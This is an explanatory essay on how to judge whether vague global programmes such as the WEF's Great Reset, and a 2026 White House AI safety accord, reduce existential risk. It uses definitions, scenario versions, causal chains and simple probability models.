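# How to judge whether a large, vaguely specified global initiative reduces existential risk

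## What is being judged, and by what standard

Governments, international bodies and private organisations sometimes launch programmes to remake the world economy or the way countries manage their common affairs. One way to judge such a programme is to ask whether it makes an existential catastrophe, roughly a disaster from which humanity could never recover, more or less likely. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the most effective ways to do good, a user named Rupert asked this about the Great Reset, a programme that the World Economic Forum (WEF) announced in June 2020. Rupert found the announcement intriguing and possibly hopeful, but could not tell whether the plan would do much about existential risks, such as those from climate change, or would mostly provide stronger safety nets for major disasters. Rupert also wondered whether it would reduce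 existential risk on balance, and worried that it would polarise politics.

Whether the Great Reset reduced existential risk depends on what the initiative was and what counts as an existential risk, and both are less settled than the question implies.

### The Great Reset as announced

The World Economic Forum (WEF) is a non-profit foundation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, and the then Prince of Wales launched the Great Reset at an online meeting on 3 June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. In his launch article, *Now is the time for a 'great reset'*, Schwab (2020) warned that the world might face its worst depression since the 1930s. He argued that piecemeal fixes would not be enough, and that every country had to take part and every industry had to change.

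Schwab's agenda had three components:

1. Governments would steer markets toward fairer outcomes. They would coordinate their tax, regulatory and fiscal policies, improve trade arrangements and create the conditions for a "stakeholder economy", in which companies answer to workers, customers and communities as well as to shareholders.
2. Public and private investment would serve shared goals such as equality and sustainability.
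3. The innovations of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's name for the current wave of digital, biological and physical technologies, would serve the public good, especially in health.

He said much less about means. For the first component, he listed changes to wealth taxes, an end to fossil-fuel subsidies, and new rules on intellectual property, trade and competition. He added that the right mix would depend on the country, but gave no rates or dates. For the second, he pointed to money that others already planned to spend, such as the European Commission's €750 billion recovery fund, and suggested green urban infrastructure and incentives for companies to improve their environmental, social and governance record. He named no instrument for the third, but described how companies and universities had collaborated on COVID-19 tests and vaccines, and asked readers to imagine the same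 effort in every sector.

*The Great Reset* (2020), the World Economic Forum's launch press release, contains no budget, target or penalty either. The WEF's own concrete plans were a call for ideas on its digital platform, and a series of online dialogues leading up to a summit in January 2021 that would link leaders in Davos with young people in more than 400 cities. It postponed the summit several times and then cancelled it. Schwab called for entirely new foundations, but in *'A golden opportunity'* (2020), a round-up of the launch speeches, the WEF made the more modest promise that the initiative would "offer insights to help inform" the people shaping economies and international relations.

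So the name covers at least two very different things. One is a series of meetings, which could affect existential risk only by changing what others did. The other is whatever governments and companies might have done in response. Some of the people who could have acted spoke in support at the launch: the heads of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund, and senior executives of Microsoft, BP and Mastercard.

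### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He contrasted this with horrible disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade. Toby Ord later gave a shorter definition with a similar meaning, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

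An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period. Global catastrophic risk is broader and includes any worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover from it. There is no agreed minimum size for such a disaster. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of 10% of the world's population killed, which today would be about 80 times as many deaths.

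Official definitions of existential risk sometimes differ from those of philosophers. The U.S. Code defines it as only the potential for human extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, reports that the United Nations disaster-risk office also includes an irreversible end of development.

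These differences between definitions can reverse the verdict on an initiative. For example, an initiative might give a single world authority enough power to prevent nuclear war and suppress pandemics, making extinction a little less likely but a permanent worldwide dictatorship more likely by a larger amount. It would reduce existential risk under the American legal definition but increase it under Bostrom's or Ord's.

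Even the word "potential" can change the answer. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed the possible definitions, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, the takeover has destroyed nothing, because the best future is still possible. Yet nearly all the probability has moved from good futures to terrible ones. Greaves concludes that an existential catastrophe is better understood as a permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where expected value means the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

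E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is the "large fraction". The bracket on the right is the loss of value from extinction, and C must cause a loss greater than the fraction α of it. Greaves suggests 90% for α but would accept 50%, so the threshold remains somewhat vague. This reading of "potential" seems right for judging initiatives, because an assessment that ignored a dictatorship with a 99% chance of lasting to the end would miss one of the outcomes people most want to avoid.

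Rupert's contrast between reducing existential risk and providing safety nets also looks less sharp once the terms are clear. If better hospitals and welfare systems saved tens of millions of lives in a future pandemic from which civilisation would have recovered anyway, they would reduce the damage from a global catastrophe without reducing existential risk. But Willis and colleagues treat the collapse of civilisation as a possible path to existential catastrophe, because the survivors might be unable to stop an asteroid, or might still have nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens within reach. A safety net lowers existential risk to the extent that it prevents a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. It is very hard to estimate how often a collapse would be permanent, and different views on this probably explain much of the disagreement about programmes like the Great Reset.

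Climate policy has the same structure. Willis and colleagues consider 2°C of warming likely, and catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world as a whole. They report an estimated probability of less than 1% for warming above 4°C, where the outcomes could be catastrophic. If that is right, most of the benefit of cutting emissions is not a reduction in existential risk, and the rest comes from preventing warming that is already unlikely. Whether extreme warming counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the definition. Greaves gives the example of extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. That could be an existential catastrophe under the broader definitions, but not under the one in American law.

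### The net effect

With the terms fixed, the quantity to estimate is a difference between two probabilities:

net effect = P(existential catastrophe with the initiative) − P(existential catastrophe without it)

A negative number means that the initiative helps. If the risk over some period would be 5.00% without an initiative and 4.98% with it, the net effect is −0.02 percentage points, or −2 basis points, a basis point being one hundredth of a percentage point. (The figures are invented.)

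Both probabilities must refer to the same stated period. The US Congress chose 30 years when it ordered the assessment that RAND worked on. The period needs an end date because humanity will eventually die out, so over an unlimited period the probability of extinction is 1 with or without the initiative. The choice of end date can also make a programme look more effective than it is. For example, a programme that delays a dangerous technology from 2045 to 2055 without making it safer looks like a success if risk is measured to 2050, even though it may have achieved almost nothing when risk is measured to 2080.

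"With the initiative" has to mean "because of the initiative", which ordinary conditional probability does not guarantee. Governments that sign an ambitious joint programme are probably on fairly good terms already, so the signing is evidence that the risk is low even if the programme is useless. A programme like the Great Reset, which exists because a pandemic struck, can instead look worse than it is.

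Greaves meets the same difficulty in defining catastrophe. In one of her cases, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public later finds out. The discovery makes the future look far worse than people had believed, but it did not make the future worse. Her remedy is counterfactual imaging. She takes each way the world might be, works out what would have followed if the event had happened there, and moves the probability to those outcomes. Facts that the event would not have changed, such as whether the regime really is permanent, keep the probability they had. Judging an initiative this way means starting from the world with its existing pandemic and level of goodwill, and asking what adding the initiative would change.

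Whether an initiative lowers or raises existential risk on balance is a separate question from how much it changes that risk. A workshop on hospital preparedness very likely lowers the risk by a negligible amount. A sweeping programme is harder to judge because it may have large effects in both directions, and a small revision to the estimate of either effect can then change whether the programme appears to lower or raise risk overall.

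Nor does "reduces existential risk" mean "is good overall". Schwab defended the Great Reset largely on grounds of fairness, employment and sustainability. A fairer tax system may be well worth having if its net effect on existential risk is zero, and a programme could lower existential risk while being unjust or ruinously expensive. Rupert's worry about polarisation belongs on both sides of this line. Political division is a cost in itself, and it enters the net effect only if it changes the chance of catastrophe, for instance by making countries less able to cooperate against a pandemic. (The Great Reset did draw hostility from left and right, as Ballotpedia's *The Great Reset (World Economic Forum)* records.)

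Some authors doubt that preventing extinction is always good. Greaves sets out the main reasons: on some views, nothing is lost if people never come into existence; on others, preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness; and some writers think humans harm other animals so much that an early end would be an improvement. Many of these doubters would still count a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe. A method for estimating an initiative's net effect cannot settle the dispute, because it takes lower existential risk as the standard.

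### Why a diffuse programme is harder to judge than a single project

An assessor can put an upper limit on how much a project to find and deflect large asteroids could reduce existential risk before learning anything about the engineering. Using the geological record and astronomical observations, Willis and colleagues estimate that objects about 3 kilometres across hit Earth roughly once every 10 million years, which gives a chance of about 3 in a million over 30 years. Even if every such impact would be an existential catastrophe, a perfect defence against them would lower existential risk over that period by at most 0.03 basis points.

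Nothing comparable is available for the Great Reset. To begin with, its content is unclear. Schwab and the economist Thierry Malleret followed the launch with a book of about 250 pages. Umbrello (2021) complained in a review, *Should We Reset?*, that the book prescribed so little that its central claim, that the world needs a Great Reset, was difficult to evaluate on its merits. Reading more of the source material therefore does not necessarily make the content clearer.

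The programme could also affect existential risk by many routes. Willis and colleagues name four factors that govern how the risks they studied are changing: the rate and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten the stability of societies, and interactions among the hazards themselves. Schwab's three components directly affect at least the first three, but it is often unclear whether they raise or lower the risk. Faster progress in biology, for example, brings better vaccines but also makes pathogens easier to engineer. An assessor who considers only the vaccines will misjudge the net effect and may mistake an increase in risk for a decrease.

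One agency can be in charge of an asteroid project, but Schwab's agenda called on every country and every industry, and the WEF could not compel any of them to act. Each country or industry could adopt part of the agenda, weaken it, or apply the agenda's label to something it already planned to do.

Finally, there is no comparison group. Researchers testing a drug can compare treated patients with untreated ones, but there is no second Earth without the global programme. Waiting for results would not help much either. Even if a programme halved the existential risk over some period from 2% to 1%, humanity's chance of surviving that period would rise only from 98% to 99%. Survival would be likely either way, so observing it would be very weak evidence that the programme worked, with a likelihood ratio of 99 to 98. The case for or against a programme therefore has to rest almost entirely on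 reasons to expect its particular actions to have particular effects.

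## Turning a vague programme into specific versions

Nobody can reason about the particular actions of a programme like the Great Reset until someone has written down what those actions might be. A practical way to do this is to replace the programme with a short list of versions, each a specific form it might take in practice, and to estimate how likely each one is. The work goes in this order:

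1. Find the operative text, meaning the part where someone undertakes to do something. Speeches, preambles and press coverage don't count. In the UN's Pact for the Future, for example, the place to look is the numbered actions.
2. Extract who has to act, what instrument they will use (a tax, a law, an audit, a meeting), how much money they have, when they have to finish, who will check, and what happens to anyone who fails.
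3. Mark every item that is missing, and leave it blank. It is tempting to fill the gap with whatever a sensible official would do, but then the assessor is judging a programme of their own invention.
4. Write three to five versions with named actors, instruments and dates. In one, nothing happens beyond talk. In another, the parties do some of what they promised. A third is what the authors hope for, and in a fourth, other interests have captured the programme and use it for their own ends.
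5. Give each version a probability, so that the total is 100%.

The probabilities only make sense if the versions do not overlap. Each version also needs a cut-off date and a description concrete enough that a supporter and a critic could later agree on whether it had happened, such as "ten G20 governments adopt a common minimum wealth tax by the end of 2025" rather than "governments cooperate more". The limit of three to five versions is a compromise. A list of two usually becomes success and failure, which hides capture, because a captured programme can look successful to outsiders. With fifteen, the individual probabilities would be mostly noise.

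### What the wording reveals

Verbs are often the best guide to how firmly people have committed themselves to the things they mention, which is harder to judge than whether a budget is missing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful test case because it is only a page long, excluding signatures. President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The accord bears on existential risk because, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, former employees of AI companies had recently warned that the technology could threaten humanity's existence.

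*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for the most capable AI models. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

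If all six companies did this well, it could matter a lot. But the signatories wrote only that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national-security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The negotiator writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The accord uses "will" only near the end, in its most firmly worded promise, that the companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices.

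The verbs may slightly understate the commitment, since Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to the four steps whether or not a law eventually required them. Even so, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its word. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, and no rules on an auditor's qualifications, independence, methods or reporting. Nor do the companies have to publish the results. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky points out that the accord neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. A company could pay a friendly auditor to examine its least important safeguard, keep the report secret, and plausibly claim to have complied.

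The White House soon filled in some of the missing details. On 3 December 2026, after the six companies met the government's AI task force, it announced a set of deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) compared these with the original text.

| Item | Accord as signed, 29 September | After the statement of 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Six named companies | The same six |
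| Instruments | Monitoring, internal team, external auditor, board committee | The same, plus a roadmap for technical controls and minimum internal standards |
| Money | Missing | Missing |
| Dates | Missing | Team, auditor and roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027; no date for finishing an audit |
| Who checks | Each company's own auditor and board committee | The same, with a first board review planned by 31 January 2027 |
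| Penalties | Missing | Missing |

The test of wording also applies to the new statement. According to the text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having minimum standards in place, but each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. A company that tries to meet the January date and fails would therefore not have broken its word.

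The dates make the talk version less likely. To illustrate, someone who gave it 40% in October might reasonably give it 25% now, and move most of the difference to the version in which companies do part of what they promised. The dates also let outsiders check progress. If three of the companies still have no auditor in January, the talk version becomes more likely again. If all six have hired one, it becomes less likely, but the hiring would be poor evidence that the programme was working as hoped, because a company that wanted a flattering report would also hire an auditor. A board delaying a profitable model after a bad audit would be much stronger evidence.

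The voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to President Joe Biden's administration in 2023 suggest what the partial version might look like. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review a year later that found some progress on testing models for weaknesses, on cybersecurity and on insider threats. The companies had more left to do on publicly reporting their systems' capabilities and on giving third parties a way to report problems. It is unclear how much of the progress the pledge caused. If the accord goes the same way, companies will do most of the internal work and less of what would let outsiders check it.

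### How little the Great Reset contains

The same exercise produces few entries for the Great Reset. Only the World Economic Forum (WEF) had anything to do, since none of the programme's prominent supporters committed to carrying out any part of it. The WEF's activities included a call for ideas and meetings, and *The Great Reset Conspiracy Smoothie*, Naomi Klein's essay in The Intercept, also mentions articles, videos, webinars and podcasts. The entries for money and penalties stay blank, the only date was that of the cancelled summit, and nobody was responsible for checking progress.

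Schwab used stronger verbs than the accord did, writing that every country "must" take part and every industry "must" change. But a strong verb is not enough, because its subject also has to be someone who has agreed to act, and its object has to be something others can observe. An example that meets both conditions is "We will hire an auditor by 31 December." Schwab's claim about countries meets neither, since no country had agreed to anything and it is unclear what taking part would involve.

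With so little text to go on, the versions have to come mostly from Schwab's list of possible policies and from what the participants had reason to want. In June 2020 an assessor might have written these, with the end of 2025 as the cut-off:

| Version | What happens by the end of 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | The WEF publishes and holds meetings. No government or large company adopts a significant measure through the programme. | 70% |
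| Partial | Two or three G20 governments adopt an item from Schwab's list through the programme, such as ending a fossil-fuel subsidy, and some large companies adopt common environmental and social targets. | 15% |
| As Schwab hoped | Most G20 governments coordinate their tax, regulatory and fiscal policies and steer investment toward shared goals. | 1% |
| Captured by companies | At least one major government drops a planned regulation because companies in the programme have promised to act voluntarily. | 12% |
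| Captured by governments | At least one major government uses the programme to justify keeping pandemic surveillance permanently. | 2% |

If two of these happened together, the assessor would count the one with the larger consequences. European recovery spending would not count towards any of them, since the European Commission was planning it anyway.

The probabilities are rough judgements, and another assessor might put talk at 50% or 85%. A figure of 10% would be hard to justify, because nobody with the power to change a law had promised to do so. The WEF's history is further evidence against such a low figure. Klein names earlier Davos themes that sounded much like the Great Reset, including "Rethink, Redesign, Rebuild" in 2010 and "The Great Transformation" in 2012, and argues that the new programme mostly repackaged what Davos already did. She also gives the strongest argument for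 taking capture by companies seriously, which is that governments will feel less pressure to regulate, tax or break up large companies if those companies can create the impression that they are about to reform themselves.

The first version may not have a net effect of zero, because talk itself can have consequences. Klein describes how Jason Kenney, then premier of oil-producing Alberta, attacked the Great Reset as a set of failed socialist ideas. She thinks he did it to slow the momentum toward climate action.

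### Judging only the best or the worst version

People who like a programme tend to judge the version its authors hope for. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), for example, argues that the market will enforce the White House accord, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and an investor backlash. This version is possible but probably not the most likely, because customers and investors can only punish what they know about, and the accord does not require anyone to publish an audit.

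The opposite error is to judge only the version that critics fear. Gary Marcus, an AI critic quoted in Nautilus, reads the accord as the companies agreeing not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice. Fears about the Great Reset went much further. According to Klein, people on the far right saw a plan for a green socialist dictatorship, people on the far left saw a plan for one run by drug companies, and both expected forced vaccination. Klein's own reading is far more careful, but she too writes that the good parts "won't happen" and some bad parts "certainly will", which amounts to giving them probabilities of 0% and 100%.

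Both errors are easiest to make where the text leaves out details, because readers fill the gaps according to how much they trust the authors. Writing down several versions makes the disagreement explicit. A supporter and a critic may find that they agree about what each version would do and disagree only about how likely each one is.

The feared version should stay on the list even when it is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Great Reset Schwab hoped for would lower existential risk by 50 basis points and that permanent surveillance would raise it by 100. At the probabilities in the table, Schwab's version contributes an expected reduction of 0.5 basis points and the surveillance version an expected increase of 2. An assessor who considered only Schwab's version and treated it as certain would overstate its contribution a hundredfold. Dismissing the surveillance version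 as paranoid would leave out the larger of the two effects.

### Is it better to be vague on purpose?

Drafters may leave a programme vague because they have not worked out the details, or they may do it deliberately. The best argument for deliberate vagueness is that a vague text gets signatures that a precise one would not. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that, on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. His administration had also been suspicious of outside safety evaluators, and Eastland notes that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump might well have refused to sign a text that named the auditors and gave them the power to stop a release.

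Once people have signed, others can tighten the terms. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, describe soft law (standards and promises without legal force) as a tool for when governments are too slow to agree on binding rules. One sentence in the accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, and the first deadlines came about nine weeks after the signing. Vague terms can also last longer. National Law Review reasonably argues that a duty to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed rules about a technology that changes every few months.

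But signatures on a vague text may mean very little. If each party can read the text as a description of what it already does, they have not agreed to do anything new. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had already promised to. A vague text can also leave out measures that the parties might have accepted. According to Nautilus, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a couple of weeks before the accord for slower development and for regulation of all the leading American AI companies, with third-party audits and evaluators permanently embedded in them. The heads of OpenAI and xAI had publicly agreed with at least part of this. The accord kept the outside auditors but did not mention slowing down.

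A weak agreement may even prevent a stronger one by making the problem look solved. Klein has this worry about the Great Reset, and Marcus has it about the accord. Voluntary promises can also weaken when a government changes. When FedScoop asked 16 companies in late 2024 whether they would keep their commitments to Biden after Trump took office, only some explicitly said yes.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a vague first text makes a precise second one more likely, which varies by case. A precise text is more likely if some body is responsible for tightening the terms and the parties have agreed to meet again. The accord has regular meetings, and since October there has also been a task force. When the task force launched, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that nothing gave it a role in enforcing the pledge, but two months later it was agreeing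 deadlines with the companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the task force's reported charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches.

It also matters which terms get tighter, and so far they have mostly been the easy ones. A large AI company can readily form a team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. Publishing a critical audit or holding back a profitable model could badly hurt its business, but the December deadlines cover neither. The defence of deliberate vagueness is therefore plausible for the accord, though still unproven. It is much weaker for the Great Reset, which had no signatories whose promises anyone could tighten.

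## Tracing how each version could change existential risk

If two or three G20 governments ended a fossil-fuel subsidy, as in the partial version of the Great Reset, an assessor would still need a mechanism to conclude that existential risk would change. A mechanism is a chain of causes leading from the action to a change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. "A fairer and greener economy will make the world more resilient" is not a mechanism, because it doesn't specify a catastrophe or any causal steps that someone could check for errors.

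### Writing a mechanism as a chain

For the subsidy, the chain might go like this, with the evidence for each link in brackets:

1. The governments end the subsidy and do not replace it with a tax break that does the same thing (budgets and tax laws).
2. Fuel becomes more expensive, and people in those countries burn less of it (prices and sales).
3. World emissions fall, because people elsewhere do not burn all the fuel that these countries gave up (emissions statistics, compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise).
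4. Lower emissions make warming above 4°C less likely (climate models).
5. Because such warming is less likely, so is a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers (almost no direct evidence).

Anyone could check the first two links within a few years. The third needs an estimate of the baseline, the fourth depends on models, and nobody can observe the fifth. Most chains get harder to check as they get closer to the catastrophe, so it helps to write beside each link what would show it to be false. It also helps to ask where the effect is likely to shrink. The third link is an obvious candidate here, because if people in other countries burn half of the fuel saved, half of the benefit is lost.

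Every link between an initiative and a change in risk has to be a cause, and it is easy to include one that isn't. In a 2024 update to his work on existential risk, Ord gives two reasons why climate change looks less dangerous than it once did. People's actions kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Researchers also found evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than many had feared, which means the risk had always been lower than it seemed. Only the first kind of change can count as an effect of a climate programme, even if published estimates of risk fall by much more during it.

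### Three layers of defence

A chain is easier to write if the assessor knows where it could join the path to a catastrophe. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide that path into three stages, with a layer of defence at each. Prevention stops a disaster from starting. Response stops it from reaching a global scale. Resilience lets some people survive a global disaster and eventually rebuild. To cause extinction, a disaster has to get through all three layers, so

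P(extinction) = P(disaster starts) × P(it becomes global) × P(it kills everyone)

The second and third probabilities are each conditional on the disaster having got through the previous layer. "Kills everyone" also covers cases where some people survive the disaster but cannot recover and later die out.

This example uses invented numbers for an engineered pandemic over the next 30 years. If there is a 10% chance that one starts, a 20% chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe and a 5% chance that the catastrophe ends in extinction, the extinction risk is 10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%, or 10 basis points. A programme that cuts the second probability by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, lowers the extinction risk by one basis point, to 0.09%.

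Cutting either of the other terms by a tenth would also remove one basis point. But the effect of a cut in percentage points depends on the term, so a two-point cut removes two basis points if it comes from the first term and four if it comes from the last. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes, and asking which of the three probabilities people could halve the most times with a given amount of money. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies than on containing the damage.

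The layers help with Rupert's question about safety nets. In a pandemic, paid sick leave acts mostly on the middle layer, because infected people who can afford to stay at home infect fewer others. Spare hospital capacity also acts on that layer if it lets doctors find and isolate cases early. Food reserves act on the last layer by keeping survivors alive and organised after trade has broken down. None of these measures does much to stop somebody from releasing a pathogen.

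Lower emissions mainly affect the first term, and for a different disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that prevention could fail for climate change in two ways. People may not know how much damage they are doing, for instance because the climate is more sensitive than they expect, or they may know and still fail to cooperate. An international programme that gets governments to act together addresses the failure to cooperate, but the lack of knowledge calls for research. Emissions cuts do little about an engineered pandemic unless they also reduce some wider source of instability, and that effect would have to be traced separately.

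The last term is usually the least certain. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are well worth preventing, but that it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction. If the 5% in the pandemic example were 0.5%, the programme would reduce existential risk by 0.1 basis points instead of 1. An assessor should probably try several values for this term before spending much time refining the others.

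Evidence about resilience is also hard to use to support a whole programme. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world could best withstand global disasters, found that the resilience factors mentioned most often in the literature were food self-sufficiency, geographic isolation, decentralisation and good governance, including lower inequality. Schwab's aim of fairer outcomes might therefore strengthen the third layer a little. But many of these factors conflict, and even Australia, which did well across the widest range of disasters, would need trade and international cooperation.

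Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes. The version of the Great Reset in which a government makes pandemic surveillance permanent needs a different chain of events. Surveillance might end organised opposition and lead to a dictatorship that no rival state can remove, which then spreads across the world and lasts. An assessor who applied the three layers to this version would probably rate its risk as zero, because the chain doesn't require anyone to die.

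### Risk factors and security factors

Some of the most important effects of a global programme are indirect. A war between great powers might not kill everyone, but it could lead governments to rush dangerous weapons into use and stop them from cooperating against a pandemic. Toby Ord calls such a war an existential risk factor, something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe whether or not it could cause one directly. A trusted institution for settling disputes between nuclear powers might be a security factor, which lowers that probability. Ord suggests looking for risk factors among the things that put humanity under stress or make good decisions harder.

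To estimate how much a factor contributes, compare the total risk at the factor's present level with the total risk at its lowest level:

contribution = P(existential catastrophe, factor at present level) − P(existential catastrophe, factor at lowest level)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, and that existential risk would be 7% with such a war and 4.5% without one. The present risk is then 20% × 7% + 80% × 4.5% = 5%. At the factor's lowest level, there is no chance of war and the risk is 4.5%, so the factor contributes half a percentage point, or 50 basis points. A treaty that cut the chance of war from 20% to 18% would remove a tenth of this, or 5 basis points. As with the net effect, the 7% and the 4.5% should differ only because of the war itself.

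Real estimates are much less precise. *Great power conflict*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a rough guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. If that risk is proportional to the chance of war, a programme that made war a tenth less likely would remove between 0.5 and 20 basis points, before counting any indirect effects. Even the bottom of this range may be more than a narrow project could achieve, so diplomacy can matter a great deal when assessing a programme that never mentions extinction.

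Risk factors can also make an assessment sloppy, because almost anything good can be described as reducing one. The three layers offer a check. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that extinction becomes less likely only if at least one particular risk becomes less likely to get through at least one layer. So a claim that better global governance lowers the risk of extinction should come with an example, such as faster sharing of virus samples, which would lower the chance that an outbreak becomes global.

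Their example of how a factor works comes from aviation. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. Airports normally keep taxiing planes away from planes that are taking off, but a terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra traffic to this one, and the congestion made the usual separation impossible. The attack contributed indirectly to the deaths by disabling the precaution that would have prevented them. A global catastrophe could likewise disable humanity's defences, so that a second one soon afterwards causes an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

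### Broad and targeted programmes

In the 2013 talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguishes targeted attempts, which address specific, pivotal challenges, from broad attempts, which make humanity better able to deal with a wide range of challenges. Developing a vaccine against a likely pandemic virus is targeted, while improving schools is broad because the benefits come through ripple effects that nobody can list in advance.

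The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes two things "broad" can mean, many steps in a chain or many different chains. Success becomes less likely as a chain gets more steps, and more likely as the number of chains grows. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, a chain of three steps works about 51% of the time and a chain of ten only about 11%. With ten independent chains of ten steps each, the chance that at least one works is about 68%. But the chains that start from the Great Reset are not independent, because nearly all of them share a first step, in which some government does something because of it. If that step fails, all the chains that share it fail too.

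Supporters of broad work often argue from history that general improvements such as education, science and better government have an impressive record, while few people foresaw a specific problem centuries away and solved it. Someone in 1800 could not have worked on nuclear war directly, but could have helped build a society that handled it better. *Extinction of the human species* supports a version of this argument. If the greatest dangers are future technologies, then foresight, good institutions and spare resources will help against threats that nobody can yet name.

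The record of broad progress is less convincing as evidence about existential risk, because it mostly shows people becoming richer and healthier, and the same progress also led to nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks that most existential risk comes from one or two technologies will also ask how a general improvement would affect those technologies, and will usually find that only a small part of it would. Targeted work has the practical advantage that others can see whether it is succeeding.

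It seems reasonable to count broad benefits but give them little weight. If nobody can write out a causal chain from a programme to lower existential risk, the claim that "it will have many good ripple effects" is a reason to expect a small effect of uncertain sign, since ripple effects can also do harm. Schwab's agenda is almost entirely broad. The main exception is his hope that companies and universities would collaborate on other problems as they had on COVID-19 tests and vaccines. That could become a short, checkable chain if somebody named the disease and paid for the work.

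### Whether faster progress makes the world safer

Almost every large economic programme changes how fast economies grow and how soon new technologies arrive, through taxes, investment or trade rules. Ord lists global economic stagnation as a risk factor, which suggests that faster growth would reduce existential risk. Many people have the opposite intuition, since technology created most of the risks that now worry them.

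Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a mathematical argument that faster is usually safer. They begin with the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a given year if civilisation has survived until then. In their first model, it depends only on the level of technology. At one level people can build nuclear weapons but have no reliable way to prevent their use. At another they can engineer viruses but also detect and treat them. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, X, and

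P(survival) = e^(−X)

Suppose that civilisation has to pass through a dangerous range of technology with a hazard rate of 1% a year. If this takes 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the probability of survival is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If progress is twice as fast, civilisation passes through the same range in ten years. The cumulative hazard falls to 0.1, and the probability of survival rises to about 90%. The general formula has the same logic:

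X = ∫ [hazard rate at technology level A ÷ speed of progress at level A] dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster through any range lowers the total.

In this model, halting technological progress makes long-term survival unlikely. If technology stopped at a level with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. Going back to an earlier, safer time would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

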